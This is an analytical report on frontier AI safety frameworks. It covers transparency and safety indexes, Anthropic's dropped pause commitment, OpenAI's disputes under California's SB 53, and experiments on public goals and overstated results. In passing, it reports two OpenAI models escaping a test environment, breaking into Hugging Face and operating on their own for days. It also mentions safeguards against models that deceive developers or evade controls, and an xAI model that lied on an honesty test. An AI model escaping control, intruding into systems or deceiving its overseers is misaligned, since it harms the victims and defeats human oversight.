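The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford University, covers much more than safety, including where a company got its training data, how much computing power it used and how people use the finished model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, December 2025) reported that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year.

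Some of the fall may come from changes in the scoring. The 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and this might explain part of the drop in Meta's score from 60 to 31. The 2025 edition also added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, but that cannot explain a drop in Meta's own score.

Stanford University (2025) found that the 13 companies fell into three clusters, with average scores of around 75, 35 and 15, and that IBM scored highest. IBM's top score makes the index hard to use as a guide to safety plans, because METR found only a summary of IBM's practices in place of a safety framework. A company can disclose a lot about how it built a model without saying much about what it would do if a later one became dangerous.

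For the latest edition of its AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked experts to grade companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Overall, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

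These framework grades are more recent than the SaferAI study. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so their 34% does not apply to its February 2026 replacement. SaferAI also published an earlier round of scores in July 2025, reported in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), and updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

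Anthropic kept the best framework grade, a B-, even though one of the experts wrote that its retreat from pausing had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The experts could weight each indicator as they liked, and they evidently gave Anthropic credit for detail, outside reviews and clear responsibility. Someone who sees only the grade would not know about the expert's criticism.

The grades for companies without a framework are harder to interpret. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no framework, got a D-, just below xAI, which has one. The experts gave them some credit for signing general safety commitments and for having dedicated safety teams. This may be a reasonable way to judge a company, but it means the framework grade measures more than the framework.

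### Who sets the test and who marks it

The four projects used different evidence and different people, which explains some of their disagreements.

| Project | What counts as evidence | Who chose the criteria | Who gave the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of the safety framework | SaferAI researchers, who adapted standards from other industries | Two researchers, each marking different criteria, with two more checking |
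| Wang and colleagues | Public statements by the company | The researchers, using the White House's wording | Two researchers, each marking everything |
| Xiong and colleagues | Transparency reports, some written by the companies | The index team, with an advisory board | The index team |
| Future of Life Institute | Public documents, news reports, test results and a company survey | The institute, using SaferAI's criteria for frameworks | Seven outside experts |

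Companies had some influence over the evidence. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) explains that seven of the thirteen companies in the transparency index submitted their own reports, while the index team wrote the other six, including Anthropic's. A company that answers questions may score better than an equally open one that leaves the team to search for information. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index returned its survey, and the four that didn't were all among the five lowest scorers. Not responding may have lowered their scores, or they may have had little to report.

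The graders' interests could also affect the scores. SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and then ranked G42 third out of twelve. Its researchers disclose SaferAI's role and publish the reasons for every mark, so readers can check whether they were generous. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, but it left the grading to experts it chose partly for having no conflicts of interest.

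Only Wang and colleagues report how often scorers agreed. Their two scorers initially gave the same answer in 363 of 480 cases (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest. The researchers call this substantial agreement. But on yes-or-no questions, two people giving points at random, at the same rate as in the final scores, would agree about half the time. The scorers' agreement was roughly halfway between that level and perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous commitments and to differences in how much detail companies had published.

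Stelling and colleagues revised their marks until few disagreements remained, but do not say how many there were at the start. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a C could mean that all the experts thought a company mediocre or that they disagreed sharply. Some of its grades are also close to a boundary. OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, but is listed as a C+ in one paragraph of the index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported it as a C.

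Broad patterns are more reliable than exact scores. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in the SaferAI study, the White House study and the Future of Life Institute's index, although their methods differed. The agreement on frameworks is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence.

Further down the rankings, the order depends on what graders count. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they counted only written commitments, and Meta's were more explicit, whereas other graders also counted things such as safety research.

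### Could a reader of a high-scoring document say what comes next?

A company can raise its score by adding detail that few readers will understand. Amazon got the highest score for describing how it protects its models, 74%, partly because its description runs to nearly three pages and names specific encryption standards. A security engineer could learn a lot from those pages, but a legislator might not learn whether Amazon thinks its protection is adequate for the models it expects to build next year.

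Most of the SaferAI criteria concern what a company does now or would do if a model became dangerous. The criterion closest to the direction of safety work is whether a company has credible plans to develop ways of showing that highly capable models are safe. It counts for 1.5% of the total score, and no company scored more than 25% on it. Stelling and colleagues noted that Anthropic had promised to make a positive case for the safety of such models but had no road map for doing so.

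Anthropic published its Roadmap in February 2026, after the study's scoring was finished. The study's rules might give the Roadmap little credit, because its goals are on a separate page and the study considered only the frameworks themselves. This rule is defensible because it stops large companies from gaining marks just by publishing more. But it also means that readers can learn very little from a framework's score about whether a company has told the public what it plans to do next.

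The two scorers in the White House study had studied the same commitments, but they initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers. This is the closest this research comes to evidence about comprehension. The scorers were deciding whether a company's past actions satisfied a promise, which is easier in one respect than predicting what the company will do, because they could look up what had happened. Other readers, with less time and no agreed criteria, would probably disagree more often.

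A reader can understand a framework and still be wrong about what the company does. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without a system card. When the SaferAI study ranked Anthropic's framework first, the company's biological weapons filters were still off for its contractors, which readers could not have learned from the framework.

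## Disputes over what the published wording means

Researchers who score a safety framework can call a sentence vague, but they rarely find out what its writers meant. Public disputes reveal more, because outsiders commit to one reading and the company has to respond. Anthropic and OpenAI have both faced such disputes in 2026. These cases are unrepresentative, since wording that everyone understands doesn't cause disputes, but they show that careful readers can expect different things from the same text.

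### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the hard commitment in its old policy. Many readers had taken it to mean that the company would stop developing dangerous models if its safeguards weren't ready. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out in their analysis for GovAI that the commitment had always included an exception.

The exception in the first version, from 2023, was narrow. Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. The second version required much less, only that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

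The second exception covered something quite likely in a competitive industry, unlike the first, which covered a situation that might never occur. It was also in a footnote, so people who knew the policy from its summary or news reports could easily have missed it.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that its policy was a binding promise and failed to correct that impression. Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the new version, mostly agrees. He says people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that the company is responsible for this. Some of its staff seem to have read the policy the same way. Karnofsky had not expected people to treat it as hard commitments that would be very difficult to revise.

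Even a reader who knew about the footnote would probably have wrongly expected Anthropic either to pause one day or to announce that a competitor's behaviour had forced it to use the exception. Instead, Anthropic rewrote the policy, as it had always been free to do, at a time when Karnofsky did not think the catastrophic risk from existing models was high.

### Why not keep the promise and use the exception?

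Karnofsky argues that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of safety frameworks. When he and METR developed the idea of these frameworks, they wanted companies to work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that regulators might later adopt, and build agreement about the risks. In its introduction to the idea, METR suggested that developers write exceptions into their policies, and said that a company using an exception should tell its staff, its board and the government that continuing was no longer safe.

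Anthropic could have kept its old promise until it needed the exception, and using the exception would then have alerted the public. Karnofsky grants that waiting might not have been a mistake, but he doubts that the alert would have worked. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company could spend years in this "grey zone", and Karnofsky fears that one that paused there would seem to be raising a false alarm.

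He also thought that two incompatible plans would have confused staff, who would have followed the Roadmap in their daily work while the old policy still listed safeguards that nobody expected to finish in time.

The grey zone is a good reason to doubt that a pause by one company would persuade the others, but it doesn't excuse leaving readers with the wrong impression for more than two years. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a change is dishonourable. This is reasonable for a working plan, but a promise is useful to outsiders largely because it is hard to change. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many people had relied on Anthropic's promises when making important decisions.

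### Two close readings of the new policy

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, whereas Anthropic would probably draw less attention by admitting a high risk in a Risk Report and defending the release anyway.

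Williams and Freund became more positive after studying it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, falling behind its competitors. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would give it a reason to play down how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also liked the Roadmap because its near-term goals make it easier to judge whether the company's plans are realistic.

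Anthropic reversed the starting point of its safety policy. The old policy began with strong future safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if competitors did less. The new one begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic strengthens if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. When competitors are careless, both policies may lead to the same safeguards. But Anthropic would previously have had to explain why it was lowering its standards, whereas now outsiders have to notice that it hasn't raised them.

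Mowshowitz read the new policy closely and remained critical, calling it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". For the most dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that a catastrophe has not become much more likely. He points out that each company will presumably judge its own argument. He valued the old safety levels because they constrained Anthropic, or at least forced it to admit when it had not done what it agreed to. He also worries that Anthropic may no longer prepare to be physically able to pause.

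Mowshowitz and the GovAI researchers disagree about whether the change was good, but they largely agree on what the new text means. They all think few of its promises bind the company and that readers have to rely heavily on Anthropic's account of itself. The new policy therefore seems easier to understand than the old one, at least for specialists with time to study it. But Williams and Freund could not tell whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the promises it still makes regardless of what its competitors do.

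### California makes the wording a legal matter

Nobody could fine Anthropic for revising a voluntary policy, but California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gave the wording of safety frameworks legal weight. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the law applies to AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

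California's AI safety law requires a company to follow its own framework and prohibits misleading statements about whether it has done so (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nolan adds that the law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

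Companies choose most of the rules themselves and may change them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' promises, summarised the law as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it, and don't violate it. A company that finds one of its rules too strict can therefore rewrite it before releasing a model. If it releases the model first and explains the rule afterwards, somebody has to decide what the rule meant.

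### A safeguard with a disputed condition

That question came up within weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its framework.

A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the capability, risk and safeguards for each level. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, it requires safeguards "against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment" that meet OpenAI's High standard. These safeguards are meant to protect OpenAI from a model that deceives its developers or evades their controls while staff are using it.

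The risk description in the neighbouring column includes a condition that is missing from the safeguard. Under that description, the danger to OpenAI's controls arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it.

| Question | Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When does OpenAI need the safeguards? | When a model is High for cybersecurity | When a model is High for cybersecurity and also has long-range autonomy |
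| Did GPT-5.3-Codex need them? | Yes | No, because it had not shown long-range autonomy |
| Was the wording clear? | Even if it wasn't, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release | It was "ambiguous" |

OpenAI gave its interpretation in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It said it had "recently realized" that the wording could give the wrong impression and promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

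The Midas Project's reading is more natural, though the text gives OpenAI some support. OpenAI wrote conditions into other safeguards in the same list, such as protections against misuse "for external deployment", and could have done the same with autonomy. A second table in the framework already mentions a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any tracked area, so the cybersecurity entry would add little if it required the same combination. In OpenAI's favor, the column of safeguards is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which could mean that a safeguard applies only where the risk beside it exists.

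Outside readers disagreed about how clear the sentence was. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that it didn't look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026), also found it unambiguous and concluded that OpenAI had violated its framework.

But one critic had noticed the problem ten months earlier. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a review published when the framework came out, listed misalignment safeguards among the requirements for High cybersecurity capability, but with the word "probably". A footnote said that the safeguards might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that "it's not clear". Because the reviewer distrusted OpenAI and had no reason to invent an excuse for it, this is good evidence that the wording was ambiguous, and that OpenAI could have learned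 this from a public review long before it mattered.

Mowshowitz has a second objection that doesn't depend on the disputed sentence. OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, so he argues that the same caution should have led it to treat the model as autonomous. The system card helps his case, because OpenAI wrote in its account of the cybersecurity tests that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The company told Nolan that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed its judgement, but outsiders have no way to check this.

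OpenAI admitted that it monitored staff's use of the model after the fact, and that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards, so the disputed condition mattered in practice. The ambiguity may also have affected OpenAI's staff. The company had only recently noticed it, and teams preparing these safeguards could have been working from different interpretations.

### What counts as "Critical"?

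Autonomy was harder to dismiss after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Several experts interviewed for *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) thought the models had reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

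A model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Johnston believed a plain reading covered the Hugging Face attack, but he conceded the phrase about severity left room for dispute. To satisfy it, for example, the models might have needed to gain deep control of an operating system. The second definition seems closer to what happened, though OpenAI could still dispute how well protected the target was or how new the method was.

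OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the threshold. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it could strengthen its security. Outsiders know too little about what work stopped to judge whether this partial pause amounted to halting "further development".

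Johnston also asked where the misalignment safeguards were, now that OpenAI's models had operated on their own for days. After the attack, OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of autonomy as the reason its newer models didn't need the safeguards. The attack did not prove Johnston right about GPT-5.3-Codex, however, because that model was not involved.

### The missing risk tiers

In February the reporter Nolan described the promises in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as legally binding, but by July Nolan was calling that framework voluntary. In between, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as the company's framework under SB 53. Anyone checking which of OpenAI's promises had legal force now had to read this new document, which soon caused a dispute of its own.

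The new framework sorts risks into four categories and uses numbered tiers of model capability for all of them except harmful manipulation. In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, in a complaint that focused on the danger that people might lose control of a model. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for its GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

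OpenAI said that it was confident it had complied and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had tested the models against the older framework and published the results, including a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity.

A reader who compares the two frameworks can work out some of the missing information.

| Risk category | Tiers in the newer framework | Equivalent in the Preparedness Framework |
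|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical for biological and chemical weapons |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None |
| Loss of control | Three, most of them "exploratory" | Partial, through thresholds for AI that improves itself |

Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity implies Tier 3, because OpenAI defined the two in almost the same words. A missing label therefore matters much less for cybersecurity than for loss of control, where the older framework has no equivalent rating.

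It is less certain that OpenAI had promised to publish the tiers. It wrote that it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", and that it publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports. Forlini's article describes firmer promises, with a tier for every model in every category and different safeguards at each tier. But the framework has no tiers for manipulation and does not list safeguards for each tier. Even journalists who cover the company closely seem to have expected more than it had promised.

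The complaint still has some force. OpenAI also wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. If it did so for Astra, it had something to report about loss of control, yet the system cards had no section on it. Its answer to Forlini did not address this gap. The company may have published an assessment elsewhere or decided that one was not practicable, but readers could not tell from the system cards.

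### Would a number have settled it?

Clearer thresholds might prevent some of these arguments, but they can create others. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes a rule xAI adopted in August 2025 against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, xAI released a programming model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company said the rule did not apply because the model was designed for coding, so the argument was over which models the rule covered rather than the number.

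Google faced a dispute over less precise wording. It had promised new tests whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said its existing tests of Gemini 3 Pro applied, then added that it had run further safety tests. Few readers would doubt that such an increase was material, but a company can still avoid the rule by arguing that it has not really changed the model.

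Gallagher writes from the Midas Project's side of these disputes, so the cases are probably among the worst the group could find. xAI's is the more troubling because the company had published a specific rule, as critics of vague wording usually ask, and an outsider who read the 50% rule would have felt entitled to rely on it.

### Who decides?

After the first complaint against OpenAI, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it would enforce the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no public enforcement action over either complaint. Companies therefore still don't know whether the state would interpret an unclear sentence against the developer that wrote it or accept the developer's explanation of what it meant.

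New York and Illinois have passed laws modelled on California's. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could settle some disputes about whether a company followed its written policy, but probably not disputes about what the policy should have said.

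The European Union's AI Act requires the largest developers to adopt a safety framework, and a Code of Practice gives more detail on what they should do. OpenAI describes its newer framework as the "publicly available summary" of the one it maintains under the Code. This implies that a fuller version exists, so European regulators may have clearer answers than the public to some of these questions. OpenAI promises to write a plan to correct the problem if it finds it has not followed the Code.

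California still has to decide how detailed a framework should be. In a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues list this among the early choices that will affect how the state manages AI risks for years. They see SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. By that standard, even an unresolved complaint is somewhat useful, because it shows legislators which words companies and their critics interpret differently. Ziosi and colleagues disclose that one of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The writers also include Williams of GovAI and an employee of Transluce, which is assessing OpenAI's tests.

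### Does legal force make companies promise less?

If a company can be punished only for breaking promises it chose to make, it has a reason to make fewer of them and to word them loosely. Mowshowitz raised this problem in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, in which a developer with a weaker framework than OpenAI's would have had nothing to violate. He thought SB 53 rightly let people hold OpenAI to its framework but also punished the company for starting with good commitments and for being honest about not having met them.

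Gallagher's main example is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with the framework, because in Gallagher's view it was designed to be easy to follow.

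OpenAI's two frameworks allow a more direct comparison, and the result is mixed.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Also nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and wider loss of control |
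| Response to the highest level of cyber capability | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No specific response; no release if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
| Models used inside the company | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale use at High cyber capability, with the disputed condition | Covered "in some cases" |

The legal document covers more kinds of harm and includes smaller disasters, partly because the laws define what it has to cover. But its promises about what OpenAI will do are looser. This fits the theory fairly well, since the company had less freedom to choose which harms to cover than to decide how to respond to them.

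The timing fits less well, since companies were evidently able to write loosely and retreat from promises without legislation prompting them. OpenAI wrote its ambiguous sentence about misalignment in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53. Karnofsky began pushing Anthropic to drop its implied promise to pause about a year before the company did so, well before the law existed.

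Mowshowitz wondered whether Anthropic had called its Roadmap targets "public goals" to avoid violating SB 53 or New York's law. This is possible, but Anthropic had put its legal duties in a separate document two months earlier, so it had less need to soften the voluntary one. Its lawyers might still have worried about the ban on misleading statements. Karnofsky gives a simpler explanation, that staff had found hard commitments about the distant future unworkable.

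The small fines are another reason for doubt. Gallagher reports that OpenAI had a valuation of $730 billion, and a $1 million fine would be about 0.00014% of that. Mowshowitz wrote that he would not delay a model by even a day to avoid a few million dollars in fines. If he is right, the fine alone is unlikely to make a company rewrite its framework. An accusation of breaking the law may matter more, since the public understands that much more easily than a dispute about two columns of a table.

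Keeping two documents could make companies more willing to publish ambitious goals. A company that had to put everything in a legally binding framework might delete any goal it wasn't sure of meeting, and Anthropic's Roadmap would probably be shorter. But readers may assume that the more impressive document is the legally binding one. A customer who learns that Anthropic must follow its safety framework might read the Responsible Scaling Policy and mistake it for that framework.

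Legislators could reduce the incentive to promise little by setting a minimum for every framework's contents. Gallagher wants expert bodies outside the companies to write the standards under government supervision, much as an independent board writes US accounting rules. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53 is better for leaving the details open, because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best practices. Ball advised on the Carnegie report and has since joined OpenAI.

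In August 2026 OpenAI asked California for stricter rules, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen their security. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary but would also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a legal duty would apply to every company the law covers, and none could avoid it by writing a less detailed framework.

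## Experiments on public goals and on readers of disclosures

California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but a company that misses a public goal mostly risks embarrassment. Psychologists have tested whether people work harder when others know their goal, and whether having a goal tempts them to exaggerate their results. Economists have run related experiments in which readers must judge what someone has left out of a disclosure or made hard to find. Most participants in the goal experiments were students doing short tasks, so the results are indirect evidence about a large company's staff.

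### Do people try harder when others know their goal?

Psychologists define commitment to a goal as unwillingness to abandon or lower it. In a 1989 study of 190 college students, John Hollenbeck, Charles Williams and Howard Klein reported that commitment to difficult goals was higher when the goals were public than when they were private. This supports Anthropic's hope for its Roadmap, but people can feel committed and still do little. There is some evidence that feeling committed is linked to performance. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, adapted questions from the same research group to measure commitment among students about to do a word puzzle. Those who scored higher found more words.

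*Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change* (Epton, Currie and Armitage, 2017) combined 384 comparisons from randomised trials with 16,523 participants. In each comparison, one group had a specific goal and a similar group had none, or only an instruction to do its best. Goals had a small positive effect, d = 0.34, where d is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a goal did better than about 63% of the people without one.

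Epton and colleagues estimate that a goal's effect was larger by 0.41 when people set it publicly. This estimate draws on the 255 comparisons where they knew how private the goal was, 58 of which used public goals. The effect was also larger by 0.48 for group goals and by 0.44 for goals set in workplaces. A safety roadmap has all three features, but the advantages probably overlap, since a workplace trial may well use a public goal for a whole team. Public goals were also not assigned to trials at random, so some other difference between the trials could explain part of the advantage.

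The same meta-analysis, however, found no clear benefit from two practices that resemble Anthropic's. One was adding a written contract witnessed by another person (d = 0.11, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.30). The other was reviewing goals and considering changes to them based on progress (d = 0.17, from −0.05 to 0.40). Both estimates come from small numbers of trials.

Having someone else monitor progress without giving feedback looked much more useful, with an advantage of 0.60, although only 22 comparisons tested it. Harkin and colleagues (2016) also found in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* that monitoring helped more when people reported their results or made them public. If the same is true of companies, Anthropic's log of what happened to each goal may help its staff more than the original announcement did.

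Difficult goals had a larger effect (d = 0.45) than easy or moderate ones (both 0.25). This supports Karnofsky's advice to choose ambitious goals. There is less evidence for his advice to keep them achievable. Only ten comparisons used goals that people were unlikely to reach, which was too few for Epton and colleagues to analyse.

Goals also had a larger effect on the outcome they named than on related outcomes. The effect was 0.37 when researchers measured the named outcome, such as weight for people who had set out to lose weight, and 0.18 when they measured a related one, such as weight for people who had set out to resist certain foods. Safety goals usually name an action, as the food goal does, because nobody can count the catastrophes a company has prevented. A goal of logging all critical systems will probably produce more logs but may do much less to catch a dishonest insider.

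On average, the trials measured results about two weeks after people set their goals, and none followed people for more than a year. Several of Anthropic's goals run for most of a year or longer, which is long enough for enthusiasm to fade. But two-thirds of the comparisons used university students, and goals had less effect on them than on the general population, so the results could underestimate the effect of goals on employees.

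### When telling people backfires

Announcing a goal can also make people work less. Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2009), in *When Intentions Go Public*, reasoned that a student who wants to be a lawyer will feel a little more like one when somebody notices the student's plan to study hard, and so will have less need to do the studying. They tested the idea in four experiments at German universities.

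| Students | What they intended to do | Result if nobody noticed | Result if somebody noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 in psychology | Two study plans for the coming week | Acted on a plan on 2.7 days | Acted on a plan on 1.9 days |
| 30 in law | Make the best use of chances to study law | Worked on practice cases for 45.7 minutes | Worked for 41.5 minutes |
| 29 who wanted to be clinical psychologists | Watch recordings of therapy | Watched for 34.2 minutes | Watched for 29.5 minutes |
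| 24 in law | Advance their legal careers | Felt less like a jurist (3.10) | Felt more like a jurist (4.19) |

The experimenter noticed students' answers only in small ways, for example by reading what a student had written or asking whether the student had really meant to circle a certain number. In the last experiment, students told the experimenter and two supposed fellow students about their plans. They then marked a line under five pictures of the same German judge, arranged from small to large, to show how much they felt like a jurist.

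These effects are surprisingly large for such small causes. Among the 13 students most determined to become clinical psychologists, those whose plan had gone unnoticed watched the 40-minute recording for an average of 39 minutes, while those whose plan had been noticed watched for 28. The difference is almost three standard deviations, which is extremely large, and chance can easily distort a result from 13 people. Less determined students watched for about 31 minutes either way. The week-long experiment also relied on students' own reports of when they had studied.

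Still, the idea could apply to an AI developer. Many people at Anthropic presumably want to belong to a company that takes safety seriously, and publishing a list of ambitious safety goals may make them feel that they already do. The company may also receive most of the praise on the day it publishes the list.

Howard Klein's later results help to reconcile the two sets of findings. *When goals are known* (Klein and colleagues, 2020) reported four studies in which people were more committed to a goal, and performed better as a result, when they thought the person who knew about it had higher status than they did. They also worried more about how that person would judge them. Ohio State University's *Share your goals* reported that neither telling someone of lower status nor keeping the goal secret brought any benefit. Klein described the findings as contrary to those of 2009, but his team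 did not simply repeat the German experiments, so both results could be right.

The German students may have felt little pressure to live up to what they had said. In the two experiments that timed their work, the researchers presented the task as unrelated to the earlier questionnaire. In the week-long experiment, students did have to report what they had done, but this applied whether or not anyone had noticed their plans. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggested that people might avoid the problem by stating exact standards that others could check, or by planning when and how they would act. For instance, an engineer could decide that if the team builds a new tool, they will connect the logging before anyone uses it.

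When a company's roadmap has dates and its leaders ask about it, the conditions are closer to those in which Klein found a benefit. But an engineer may care much more about whether the chief executive knows the goal than whether the public does, and an internal list is enough to inform the chief executive. Publication may matter more for the chief executive, who has few superiors inside the company but has to face investors, legislators and large customers.

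### Eight words out of nine

Being judged could also tempt people to exaggerate. Schweitzer and colleagues tested this with their word puzzle. In each of seven rounds, 154 undergraduates had one minute to make words from seven letters. One group only had to do their best. A second group had a goal of nine words per round, which about a tenth of people had reached in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal and could earn $2 each time they met it.

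The students then checked their work with a dictionary and reported, for each round, whether they had made nine valid words. They put their workbooks and reports into separate sealed boxes and had no reason to think that anyone could match the two. But each student had worked on one unique set of letters, so the researchers could compare the reports with the real results without knowing anyone's name.

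| Measure | Do your best (57 students) | Goal of nine words (44) | Same goal with $2 reward (53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Really made nine words (average across rounds) | 12.0% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Claimed to have made nine words (average across rounds) | 13.5% | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| Overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Overstated after making exactly eight words | 4 of 27 times | 10 of 29 times | 16 of 33 times |

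The goal with no money attached roughly doubled the proportion of students who overstated their results at least once, though the statistical evidence for this is fairly weak. Adding money increased the proportion further, but that increase could be due to chance. In both groups with a goal, overstatement was clearly more common than understatement, so carelessness doesn't explain the pattern, because careless students would have made both errors equally often.

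Most students reported honestly, and those who cheated seem to have wanted a way to justify it. Students were most likely to cheat when they had made eight words and needed only one more. Those in the reward group held envelopes containing $14 and could have kept it all, but only one took a dollar without claiming to have earned it.

Anyone who saw only the students' reports would have overestimated how well the goals worked. The goal without a reward appeared to raise the success rate by 4.2 percentage points over doing one's best, but the real difference was 1.0 point. With the reward, the apparent gain was 19.8 points and the real gain was 12.3. Even the real gains are uncertain, because the three groups did not differ significantly in how many valid words they made.

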